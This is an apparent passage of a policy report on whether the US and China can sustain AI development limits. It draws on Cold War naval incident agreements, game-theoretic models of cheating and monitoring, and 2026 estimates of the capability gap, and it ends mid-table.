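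Two kinds of evidence suggest the agreement made a difference. In the autumn of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war. Collisions were far more likely than usual, and each side had strong reasons to intimidate the other, but Pedrozo reports no serious incident. Particular practices also stopped after complaints. Lehman said in 1983 that when a form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Changes that follow specific complaints are harder to attribute to fewer encounters. However, nearly all these witnesses were American naval officers, who had some reason to praise their own agreement.

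### The reviews in the worst years

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended most of the goodwill of the previous decade. In April 1980, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times around the Harlan County, an American ship watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach and demand new negotiations, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. Winkler (2022) reports in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the adviser's argument prevailed.

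The Americans went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the city. Their hosts were offended, and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. In 1981 the Americans took the Soviet delegation visiting Washington to a home and garden shop in Virginia, whereas the 1979 delegation had toured New York and Newport. The talks themselves remained cordial in 1981, 1982 and 1983, so the United States had shown its anger without damaging the agreement.

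A harder test came in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and the Soviet Navy harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the channel the agreement provided. The commander of the U.S. Pacific Fleet summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the Soviets stopped. At the 1984 review, the American delegation found the Soviets eager to restore confidence. One delegate thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because it gave them a relationship with the Americans that no other part of the Soviet forces had. If so, the navy had something to lose by breaking the agreement, even when the Soviet government cared little about good relations.

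According to Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, the reviews were the only direct contact between the two countries' armed forces for part of this period. It concludes that the naval channel changed the fleets' behavior more than ordinary diplomacy had through formal notes and complaints at the United Nations.

The meetings have since held up better than compliance with the rules. In November 2017, a Russian fighter flew within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea, four months after the two navies had met for a review in Rhode Island. The navies met again in Moscow in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). A government can therefore value the meetings while breaking some of the rules, and counting meetings will overstate how well an agreement is working.

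### An arms race with fewer accidents

Such agreements leave the arms race alone, which is the most obvious objection to them. The Incidents at Sea agreement did not remove a single ship or missile. Its defenders can reply that governments could sign it when they could agree on little else, and that avoiding accidents is valuable in itself. Suppose an open race carries a 2% chance per round of an accident in which each side would lose 50. Each side's expected loss is 1 a round, so rules that halved the risk would be worth 0.5 a round to each, a quarter of the 2 that mutual restraint brings. Two governments could get this benefit even in deadlock.

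However, a safer race could make restraint harder to sustain, because a better fallback weakens an agreement, as it did for the firms that Baker and colleagues studied. A government that cheated on a separate limit would lose 13.5 instead of 18 when cooperation ended. The loss shrinks only if accidents happen mainly during a race. If the rules prevent just as many accidents while both sides hold back, restraint becomes more valuable too, and a cheater loses as much as before.

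Some critics doubt that the agreements change anything, since both sides already wanted to avoid an accidental war. In the *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, published by U.S. European Command, the Navy itself says that the 1972 agreement "codified the mutual interest" of the two sides in safe navigation.

Throughout the 1960s, both navies had the interest in avoiding collisions that the U.S. European Command page describes, but they still collided. A captain who wants to avoid a collision may still not know what a foreign ship's signal means, and a pilot may still take risks to impress his commander. The 1972 agreement gave both navies the same signals and gave admirals a reason to discipline their own crews.

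The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement could not create a common interest where none existed, as the Soviet ramming of American warships off Crimea in 1988 showed. Pedrozo made this argument against a similar agreement with China, whose view of the law of the sea differs sharply from the American one. A channel for AI incidents would have the same limit. It could help two governments explain a malfunction, but not settle which uses of AI are acceptable.

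Rules that make an encounter safer may also encourage people to take more risks. Suppose two fleets approach each other closely 100 times a year, and each approach has a 1% chance of ending in a serious accident. They can expect one accident a year. If new rules halve the danger of each approach but captains respond by making 200 approaches, the fleets can still expect one accident a year. The effect could be stronger in a game of chicken, since fear of a crash makes each side give way.

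The historical evidence for this worry is weak. The United States challenged Soviet territorial claims at sea more aggressively from 1979, seven years after the agreement, and its ships came into closer contact with Soviet ones. But its purpose was to dispute those claims, and there is no sign that the agreement made it bolder. *Cold War at sea* finds that, with small exceptions, both sides' forces continued to behave professionally. Kosygin's threat of 10 June 1967 fits the worry better, because a leader who can withdraw a threat within minutes may be more willing to make one. But he might just as well have made it through an ambassador, and Johnson would then have waited longer to find out whether he meant it.

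## The case that limited deals favour the side that cheats

Many sceptics doubt that a limit on AI would bind the United States and China equally. They expect the side that keeps its word to fall behind, though Americans and Chinese disagree about which side that would be. By contrast, a ban on mock attacks binds two navies about equally, because each crew can see what the other is doing.

### The American version

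American sceptics argue that employees or the press might expose an American company that broke a limit, whereas a Chinese company could hide a violation with its government's help. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that openness puts American intelligence at a serious disadvantage, because Western laboratories are poorly protected against spies while Beijing faces few restrictions on watching its own people. He added that this disadvantage is partly offset because leading Chinese firms increasingly publish their models for anyone to study.

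Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and both governments agree to develop AI at half speed. If the United States complies while China secretly works at three-quarters speed, China closes the gap by three months a year and catches up in four years. In an open race at equal speeds, the gap would have stayed at 12 months.

*Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a Heritage Foundation brief published before the September 2026 summit, argued that the meeting should be judged by whether China kept its promises. Harding pointed to China's slow purchases of American soybeans since the previous summit in May. On AI, he advised officials to doubt that guardrails nobody could verify or enforce would "meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior", and to reject any agreement that weakened controls on advanced chips. However, soybean purchases are weak evidence about AI agreements, because they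 are much easier to track than a hidden training run.

Harding also cited an estimate that the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. If the estimate is right, a pause now would use up the period when American chips give the greatest advantage. Talks alone would use up that time only if the United States held back during them.

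Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also wants to protect the American lead. As Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, he warned in September that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. But he was arguing for a global slowdown, which he said would require cooperation with China. Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" when he played down calls for his government to slow AI development.

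### The Chinese version

Many in Beijing object to Amodei's combination of a slowdown with pressure on China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Under his plan, China would slow down while the United States kept it short of chips.

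Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) notes that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. The timetable probably did not help, since American officials had hoped for separate talks on AI before the summit but, after many delays, had to fit the subject into talks on trade, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026).

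Beijing also has reason to doubt that an American promise will outlast the president who makes it. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after agreeing to it, and has twice left the Paris climate agreement. Harding relayed a report that a deal to sell Boeing aircraft to China was faltering because Beijing feared relying on American support that Washington could later restrict, and remarked that China itself knows how to use supply chains as a weapon. China would have the same fear about any deal in which it limited its AI programme in return for chips, since a later president could stop the deliveries.

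Some Chinese people with ties to the government are more hopeful. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

### Relative gains

Both versions assume that a government should care about its rival's gains as well as its own. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made these "relative gains" central to the study of cooperation between states in a 1988 article, "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation". "Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation" (Fearon 1998) explains that a state may turn down a profitable deal for fear that its partner will grow stronger and later use that strength to threaten it or extort concessions.

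Suppose that a limit on AI brings the United States 2 a round and China 3, and that each point by which China's gain exceeds the United States' reduces the United States' payoff by 3 in later disputes. The United States would end up with 2 − 3 = −1, so it refuses. If the two could divide the total of 5 equally, neither would gain on the other and both would sign. Fearon therefore held that relative gains block a deal only if the two sides cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance of power, and he complained that supporters of the argument had not explained when such a division would be impossible. A plausible explanation in the case of AI is that nobody knows in advance which side a cap will favour, and that the obvious compensation, access to chips, is itself a source of power.

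A rival that gains more from a deal also becomes harder to deter, because retaliation may no longer work once the rival has grown stronger. But in studies of trade disputes among the United States, Europe and Japan, Fearon found little evidence that fear of a rival's larger gains, rather than ordinary hard bargaining, had prevented agreement. Washington and Beijing have better reasons than those governments did to fear each other's future strength.

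### Why a long future can delay agreement

Fearon's own explanation for missed deals is that states hold out for better terms. In his model, two states first bargain over two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each wants a different one, and both bear the costs of having no agreement until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a cheat gains for a while before the other side can respond. A deal worth z a year to a state gives it no reason to cheat if

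rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, so a low r means a long shadow of the future. Δ is the time the other side takes to detect cheating and respond, a is the yearly payoff from cheating alone, and c is the yearly cost of having no cooperation. If the states do not agree at once, their average wait for a deal is

(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

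where x − y is the difference between the two deals and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' values of c. Halving r doubles the delay in detection that a deal can survive, but it also doubles the average wait for a deal. States that care more about the future gain more from better terms and lose less by waiting for them.

In Fearon's example, each state's preferred deal is 20% better for it than the alternative, and the states discount future benefits at 10% a year. If they bargain as slowly as the model allows, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. The chance falls to 39% if the discount rate is 5%.

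Fearon thought the early Cold War arms race fitted this pattern. In 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting enough in return. Dulles expected to outlast Moscow, so he had reason to tolerate a costly race. Fearon called his historical evidence preliminary and accepted that poor monitoring had also hindered agreement before satellites. Governments can also usually offer compromises between two deals, which may shorten the wait, though it is theoretically unclear whether they do.

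Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently second, so Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Even if the threat worked, a lopsided deal would be harder to keep. With r at 10%, a at 2 and c at 0.5, a deal worth 0.5 a year to each side can survive a detection delay of up to 5.1 years. If one side gets only 0.2, the limit drops to 3.3 years, because that side has less to lose by cheating. A treaty that locked in an American lead would therefore need faster detection than one that accepted parity.

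If both governments expect the contest to end within a few years, they have less reason to hold out for better terms, but they also lose less future cooperation if they cheat. Fearon added that when states think no deal can be enforced, they may sign vague ones for other political purposes. Sceptics suspect that summit declarations on AI are deals of this kind.

### RAND's model of the race

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked when two countries would choose to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives a benefit, A, while the other receives a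 smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates wins with a lower probability, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse or war.

Suppose that A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. A country can then expect the following payoffs.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
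|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| It holds back alone | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When the shared cost, c, is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 53% chance that its rival will too. The dividing line is c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 16 in this example. Sceptics who think the winner takes everything believe A − B is very large, which makes accelerating the better choice unless they also expect c to be very large.

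The report also covers a race with many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round. Suppose that each round without AGI brings the payoffs of the standard example, and that either country will accelerate permanently if it sees the other accelerate. With a shared cost of 10, restraint can hold as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 63%. Repetition can sustain an agreement that would fail in a single round, but only if each country can see the other accelerate.

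The model leaves out the sceptics' main complaint, because its two countries are identical, with neither ahead at the start or better at hiding its work. It also assumes they agree on the size of the prize and the danger. Abraham and colleagues listed these among the model's limitations and concluded that cooperation would need ways for each side to verify what the other was doing.

### Sabotage in place of promises

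Some who distrust promises would rely on threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. The attacks could escalate from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the idea, arguing that each side already has the means to attack because large data centres are hard to move underground and most laboratories are badly protected. A rival handing AI research over entirely to AI systems would be a clear reason to act, because those systems could then improve themselves very quickly.

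This approach needs no trust, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that it is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. Arnold doubted that either could see enough. American officials might mistake chips bought for a national cloud service for preparations to break out, or miss a new algorithm that needed few chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a model that had cost much less to develop than rival American models. Spies sent to watch a laboratory can also steal its secrets, which speeds up the race.

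Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warned in *Against racing to AGI* that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, whether or not governments adopt their plan. That is true, but a mistake does more damage when the planned response is an attack. If each of two rival governments had a 5% chance a year of wrongly concluding that the other was about to break out, the chance of at least one such mistake within five years would be about 40%. In an ordinary race, the mistake might lead to more spending, while under a policy of sabotage it could start a war. Partly for this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja want graduated warnings, inspections and eventually agreements that governments could enforce by threatening sabotage. Their alternative therefore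 also leads to a deal, but with a different punishment for breaking it.

### What refusing a deal would leave unsolved

A rival can also steal models, smuggle chips and hide projects during an open race, and American agencies already accuse Chinese companies of copying models. Sceptics should therefore compare the lead the United States would lose under a deal with the lead it would lose without one. In the earlier example, cheating closed the gap by three months a year. If theft and smuggling would close it just as fast in an open race, the deal makes the United States worse off only if secret development adds to those losses.

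Many limited deals would not slow the leader. If Washington promises to report dangerous AI incidents and Beijing breaks the same promise, American laboratories can still work at full speed. Even if Harding is right to doubt that guardrails would constrain China, such a promise would not necessarily harm the United States. A more serious risk is that Washington would hold back on chip controls or sanctions to keep the talks going. Harding warned against a stable relationship that limits American responses while Chinese pressure continues. Thorbecke wanted to keep AI talks separate from the economic contest, which would reduce this risk if both governments could manage it.

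A government that refuses to talk also loses a source of information. Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that safety talks offer Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. If the sceptics are right that China's laboratories are harder to spy on than America's, the United States has more to learn from an exchange, provided that China's answers are honest or reveal something even when they are dishonest.

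### The facts still in dispute

Perhaps the most important disagreement is over how much the winner of the race would gain. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole control of vastly superhuman AI might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Fearon disagrees in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI will not make a first strike reliable or a defence against nuclear attack perfect, partly because nobody could test either under real conditions. If he is right, the loser of the race could still protect itself, and keeping a limited deal while the other side cheats would be less dangerous.

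Experts also disagree about how far ahead the United States is. Harding said it was well ahead in hardware and software, while two critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answered put the two countries only months apart. If the lead were three months instead of 12, the cheating in the earlier example would let China catch up in one year rather than four. But with a small lead, the United States would also have less to protect by refusing a deal, and the warning that China would be locked into second place would be less convincing.

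No one has shown which government would cheat more on an AI limit, since neither has yet accepted one that inspectors could test. American openness makes violations easier to expose, but a new president could still openly abandon an agreement. Leaders will have to act on their beliefs about these risks before they have the evidence to test them. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon's essay, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can really do, so a government that wrongly expects the winner to take everything may still race.

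## Whether one undetected violation could settle the contest

A government that has already won the contest has no reason to fear a return to racing. In the standard example, a cheater loses 18 when cooperation ends, but only because its rival can still race. Suppose instead that a violation wins a prize and ends the contest if nobody notices it in time, and otherwise leads to an open race worth 0. Compliance is still worth 20, so it is the better choice only if

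chance of going unnoticed × prize ≤ 20.

Inspectors with a 50% chance of noticing a violation in time can deter one worth up to 40. Deterring a violation worth 200 would require a 90% chance, and deterring one worth 2,000 would require a 99% chance.

Much of the disagreement between the five positions is about how much a violator could gain. People who rely on partial monitoring or on starting small expect a violation to bring a limited advantage that the other side can still counter. Supporters of refusal expect a gain so large that no realistic inspection could deter cheating, and many sceptics add that only one side could achieve it undetected. Hotlines and rules for warships largely avoid this problem, because violating them could not win anyone the AI race.

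### A chance of being stopped in time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. Each government values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. These assumptions give each government the following payoffs.

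| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma.

The two governments can agree to pay for monitoring before the pause begins. If inspectors then find a secret project in time, the other government restarts its own programme and both get the 1.0 of a race. The threat to restart is believable because waiting while the rival advances brings only 0.6. If inspectors find nothing in time, the cheater gets 3.2. With a chance p of timely detection, cheating does not pay if

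3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p ≤ 2.5, so p ≥ 0.7/2.2 ≈ 32%.

Monitoring must also cost each government no more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, or it will not sign.

A 32% chance is enough to deter cheating even though Gan's game has no later rounds in which to punish anyone. A cheater gives up a safe payoff of 2.5 for a gamble that may leave it with 1.0, and the risk of failure deters it.

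But if the follower tried anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Supporters of refusal can fairly call this a poor safeguard against a rival whose motives they may have misjudged. If the rival valued control at 6 instead of 4, it would gain by cheating unless the chance of timely detection were at least 44%. Under monitoring designed for the milder rival, it would therefore have reason to cheat and would usually succeed. Even if the governments spent the whole gain of 1.5 on monitoring at the start of the pause, they would raise the chance of timely detection only to 49%.

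### Why time runs out

During Gan's pause, both sides stop improving their AI, but their computing power still doubles every six months. A secret project that begins later therefore has more chips and reaches the leader's level sooner, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, while one that starts at month 24 needs only 5.74 months.

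A shorter response window makes deterrence more expensive. If inspectors make an average of m discoveries a month while a secret project is running, their chance of making at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This reaches 32% when mw = 0.383. Gan set the cost to each government at 27m, so enough monitoring to reach 32% costs each government 27 × 0.383/w, or about 10.3/w.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost to each side of enough monitoring |
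|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than accept the cost. Plan A, with its five-year pause, would therefore need some way to delay that point.

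Cheaper monitoring would help most. If it cost half as much, cooperation would be supportable until month 31.8, when too little of Gan's 36-month pause would remain for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts anyway. If it cost twice as much, the governments would never sign. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, cooperation would be supportable only until month 10.9, instead of month 18.9. The same would happen if computing power doubled every three months instead of six. By the same reasoning, a limit on new data centres would make cooperation supportable for longer, because computing power would grow more slowly.

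Shared safety research also helps by making cooperation more valuable. Gan's simulation suggested that if both governments committed to the same safety programme and let inspectors verify it, this would cut the remaining risk of catastrophe by about a third after a 36-month pause. Applying that cut to the game's 10% risk raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Both sides then have less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring, and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

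More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that relies on its own research and is still six months behind, but has as much computing power as the leader, could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could start unless monitoring became cheaper. If the two sides had equal capabilities as well, a secret project would put the cheater ahead immediately. Whether they could agree would then depend on how large a lead the cheater needed to win. If six months of full-speed progress were enough, the two sides could never agree at the original cost of monitoring. If the cheater needed 12 months of such progress, they could cooperate until month 12.4.

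### The assumptions behind month 18.9

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The monitoring cost covers only resources, not the risk that inspectors might expose military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman saw as the main obstacle to arms control.

Inspectors in the game never raise false alarms, although false alarms caused much of the harm in the earlier alarm example. If there were a 10% chance that a false finding restarted the race while both sides were complying, compliance would be worth 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.35, and deterrence would require a 39% chance of timely detection. Each side would also gain less from cooperating, so the last supportable date would fall to about month 8.

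Whether the threat to restart deters cheating depends on how dangerous the race is. Gan also tried the much higher risks from the physical side of the model, where racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower win than race, as in a game of chicken, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. With a much safer race, the threat works from the start, but the gains from cooperation are too small for either side to keep monitoring for long.

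The game also ends after a successful breakout, so the victim cannot recover or retaliate. Gan acknowledged that this assumption is stronger than the rest of the model supports. A follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader after 12 months. But if the leader restarts on schedule in month 36, it still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6, because the follower has less computing power and nobody left to copy. The violation settles the contest only if the follower can use its temporary lead to stop the leader from retaking first place, for example by sabotaging its data centres. Someone who doubts that the follower could do this could accept an agreement that would otherwise look reckless.

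### How much rivals should know about each other

Inspections also reveal how close the race is, and that knowledge can be dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied two states that each choose how much speed to give up for safety. They called a race "decisive" if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning:

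chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−d × lead)),

where d measures decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if d is 1, 65% if d is 6 and 99% if d is 50.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety improves a state's odds of winning by more. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but take more risks if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this knowledge makes the race safer unless it is highly decisive. In the case they illustrated, the knowledge makes the race more dangerous once decisiveness (d) exceeds about 6.

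The historical examples fit the theory but cannot test it, because they were chosen as illustrations. In one, the United States built missiles rapidly in the late 1950s because it believed Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet production. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Inspections might have prevented that mistake. But if one AI violation could settle the contest, inspections showing that two rivals were nearly level might make the race more dangerous if the agreement collapsed.

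In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager (2022) proposed a different use of knowledge, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, giving states that renounce nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology. When the rewards of winning are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share.

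Sharing discoveries can work where payments would fail. A laggard that accepts money falls further behind each year. Eventually it can no longer threaten to resume the race, so the leader can stop paying. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to make that threat. Stafford and Trager also showed that neither side needs perfect monitoring. But the same knowledge could help a cheating laggard catch up sooner, which shortens the response window in Gan's model. Safety research is better to share, because in that model it makes both sides safer without speeding up a secret project.

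### How far apart the two countries are

The gap between American and Chinese models is close to the one Gan assumed, although estimates vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, matched the overall performance of an American model from six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it matched one from four months earlier.

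Comparisons of scores give a different impression. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of text answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). By late October, Kimi K3's successor was fourth on a broad index of capability, three points behind the best American model, according to 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* (2026) in the South Korean newspaper ETNews.

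A model that does well in such rankings may still lack the abilities that would matter in a breakout. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the newest leading models on cyber tasks. Even a model that is only a short time behind the leaders can be much less capable. When CAISI tested how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%.

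scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the number of months also depends on how analysts count them. A Chinese model released in August that falls between American models from January and May in performance would be seven months behind if counted from the January model and three if counted from the May model. Analysts disagree about the trend too. CAISI saw a widening gap, while The Decoder reported that independent measurements showed it staying roughly constant. None of these comparisons would reveal a secret project, because they cover only models that outsiders can test.

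### Copying, computing power and catching up

A lead lasts longer if the follower has been keeping up by copying. In Gan's model, copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped. The follower's own research does not slow in this way. In the table below, the follower always starts six months behind and at the same speed, but relies on copying to different degrees.

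| Share of follower's initial progress from copying | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 6.0 | never |

Gan derived the 81% from the AI Futures Project's assumptions about the size of the lead and the time needed to catch up. The real share is in dispute. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, said they had stayed close through loopholes in export controls and large-scale copying of American models. Just Security, an online journal, cited the Brookings Institution's more cautious view that copying may partly explain how they stay close despite having much less computing power. If the American complaints about copying are right, China would slow down more during a pause than if it had kept up through its own research.

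Computing power limits what a follower can do alone. Just Security also cited a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. If China is seven months behind, has 14/74, or 19%, of the American computing power for research, and copies nothing, then by Gan's formula it would need about ten months to catch up at the start of a pause, and cooperation would be supportable for about eight. If its computing power were 40% of the American level, cooperation would be supportable for little more than one month. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes China's deficit as large and growing, but says Chinese developers try to close it by smuggling chips and using foreign hardware remotely. A secret stock of chips could therefore matter more than a few months' error in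 measuring the gap between models.

### If AI speeds up its own development

A six-month lead is worth more if each model helps to build the next one faster. Gan modelled the stretch from AI that automates the engineering behind machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end, the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast. The whole stretch takes 18 months at full speed, and the second half takes about three. A rival six months behind on the same path would have covered 29% of the stretch when the leader finished, compared with 67% if progress were steady.

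This speed is very uncertain. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which Gan consulted in October 2026, the median time for the stretch ranges from 9 to 18 months, but there is a 10% chance that it takes longer than 3.6 years in the fastest forecast and 15.5 years in the slowest. Models' current software skills suggest which country might benefit first. When CAISI asked models to rewrite programs in another programming language, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. This is evidence of a lead in one skill useful for AI research, but it does not measure how much faster the research goes.

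Gan found that doubling the length of the stretch moved the last supportable date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. But that calculation kept the payoffs and the catch-up time at the start of the pause the same. If self-improvement made a short lead decisive, the gain from cheating would grow and the agreement would be harder to sustain.

### Findings that would favour each side

When American companies restrict access to their models, the effect on Chinese progress helps show how much Chinese laboratories rely on copying them. If the laboratories keep pace, they depend mainly on their own research, and a pause would leave little time to respond, as supporters of refusal fear. If they fall behind, partial monitoring becomes more promising. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese laboratories might fall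 up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. This is early evidence for the second possibility, but a chip shortage could produce the same lag even if the laboratories copied American models as much as before.

Governments could also test how long an intelligence service takes to notice a large secret project. Each could stage a hidden training run at home and ask its own analysts to find it from the outside. In Gan's example, finding a third of such projects within the response window would deter cheating, but supporters of refusal would want analysts to find nearly all of them. The sceptics' case would be stronger if Chinese projects proved much harder to find than American ones.

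What a government could do with a temporary lead is the hardest thing to test. The United States has been at least four months ahead since 2023, yet it has not been able to stop China's AI programme. That counts against the idea that any lead of a few months is decisive, and in favour of agreements that tolerate some cheating. But the United States held those leads with weaker models than the ones a pause would freeze. If a new model could disable a rival's data centres or nuclear forces despite efforts to stop it, the case for refusing such agreements would be much stronger.

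## How much apparent cheating a state should forgive

If no single violation could settle the contest, a government that sees signs of cheating has time to choose its response. Its rival has little reason to comply if it never responds, but if it answers every sign in full, the two may keep punishing each other for something neither intended. It can forgive, which means returning to cooperation after an apparent defection, whether or not it punished the defection first. It can also be lenient, which means not punishing the first apparent defection.

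### How one mistake echoes

Tit for tat, the best-known rule for responding to cheating, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the other side's previous move. It became famous through two tournaments, with 14 and then 63 entries, in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Tit for tat was the simplest entry and won both, as Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) recount in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* and concluded that tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's design, how success was measured and the payoffs Axelrod chose.

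The programs in those tournaments never made mistakes. The table below uses the payoffs of the standard example to show what happens when two governments play tit for tat and A accidentally breaks the limit in round 2.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
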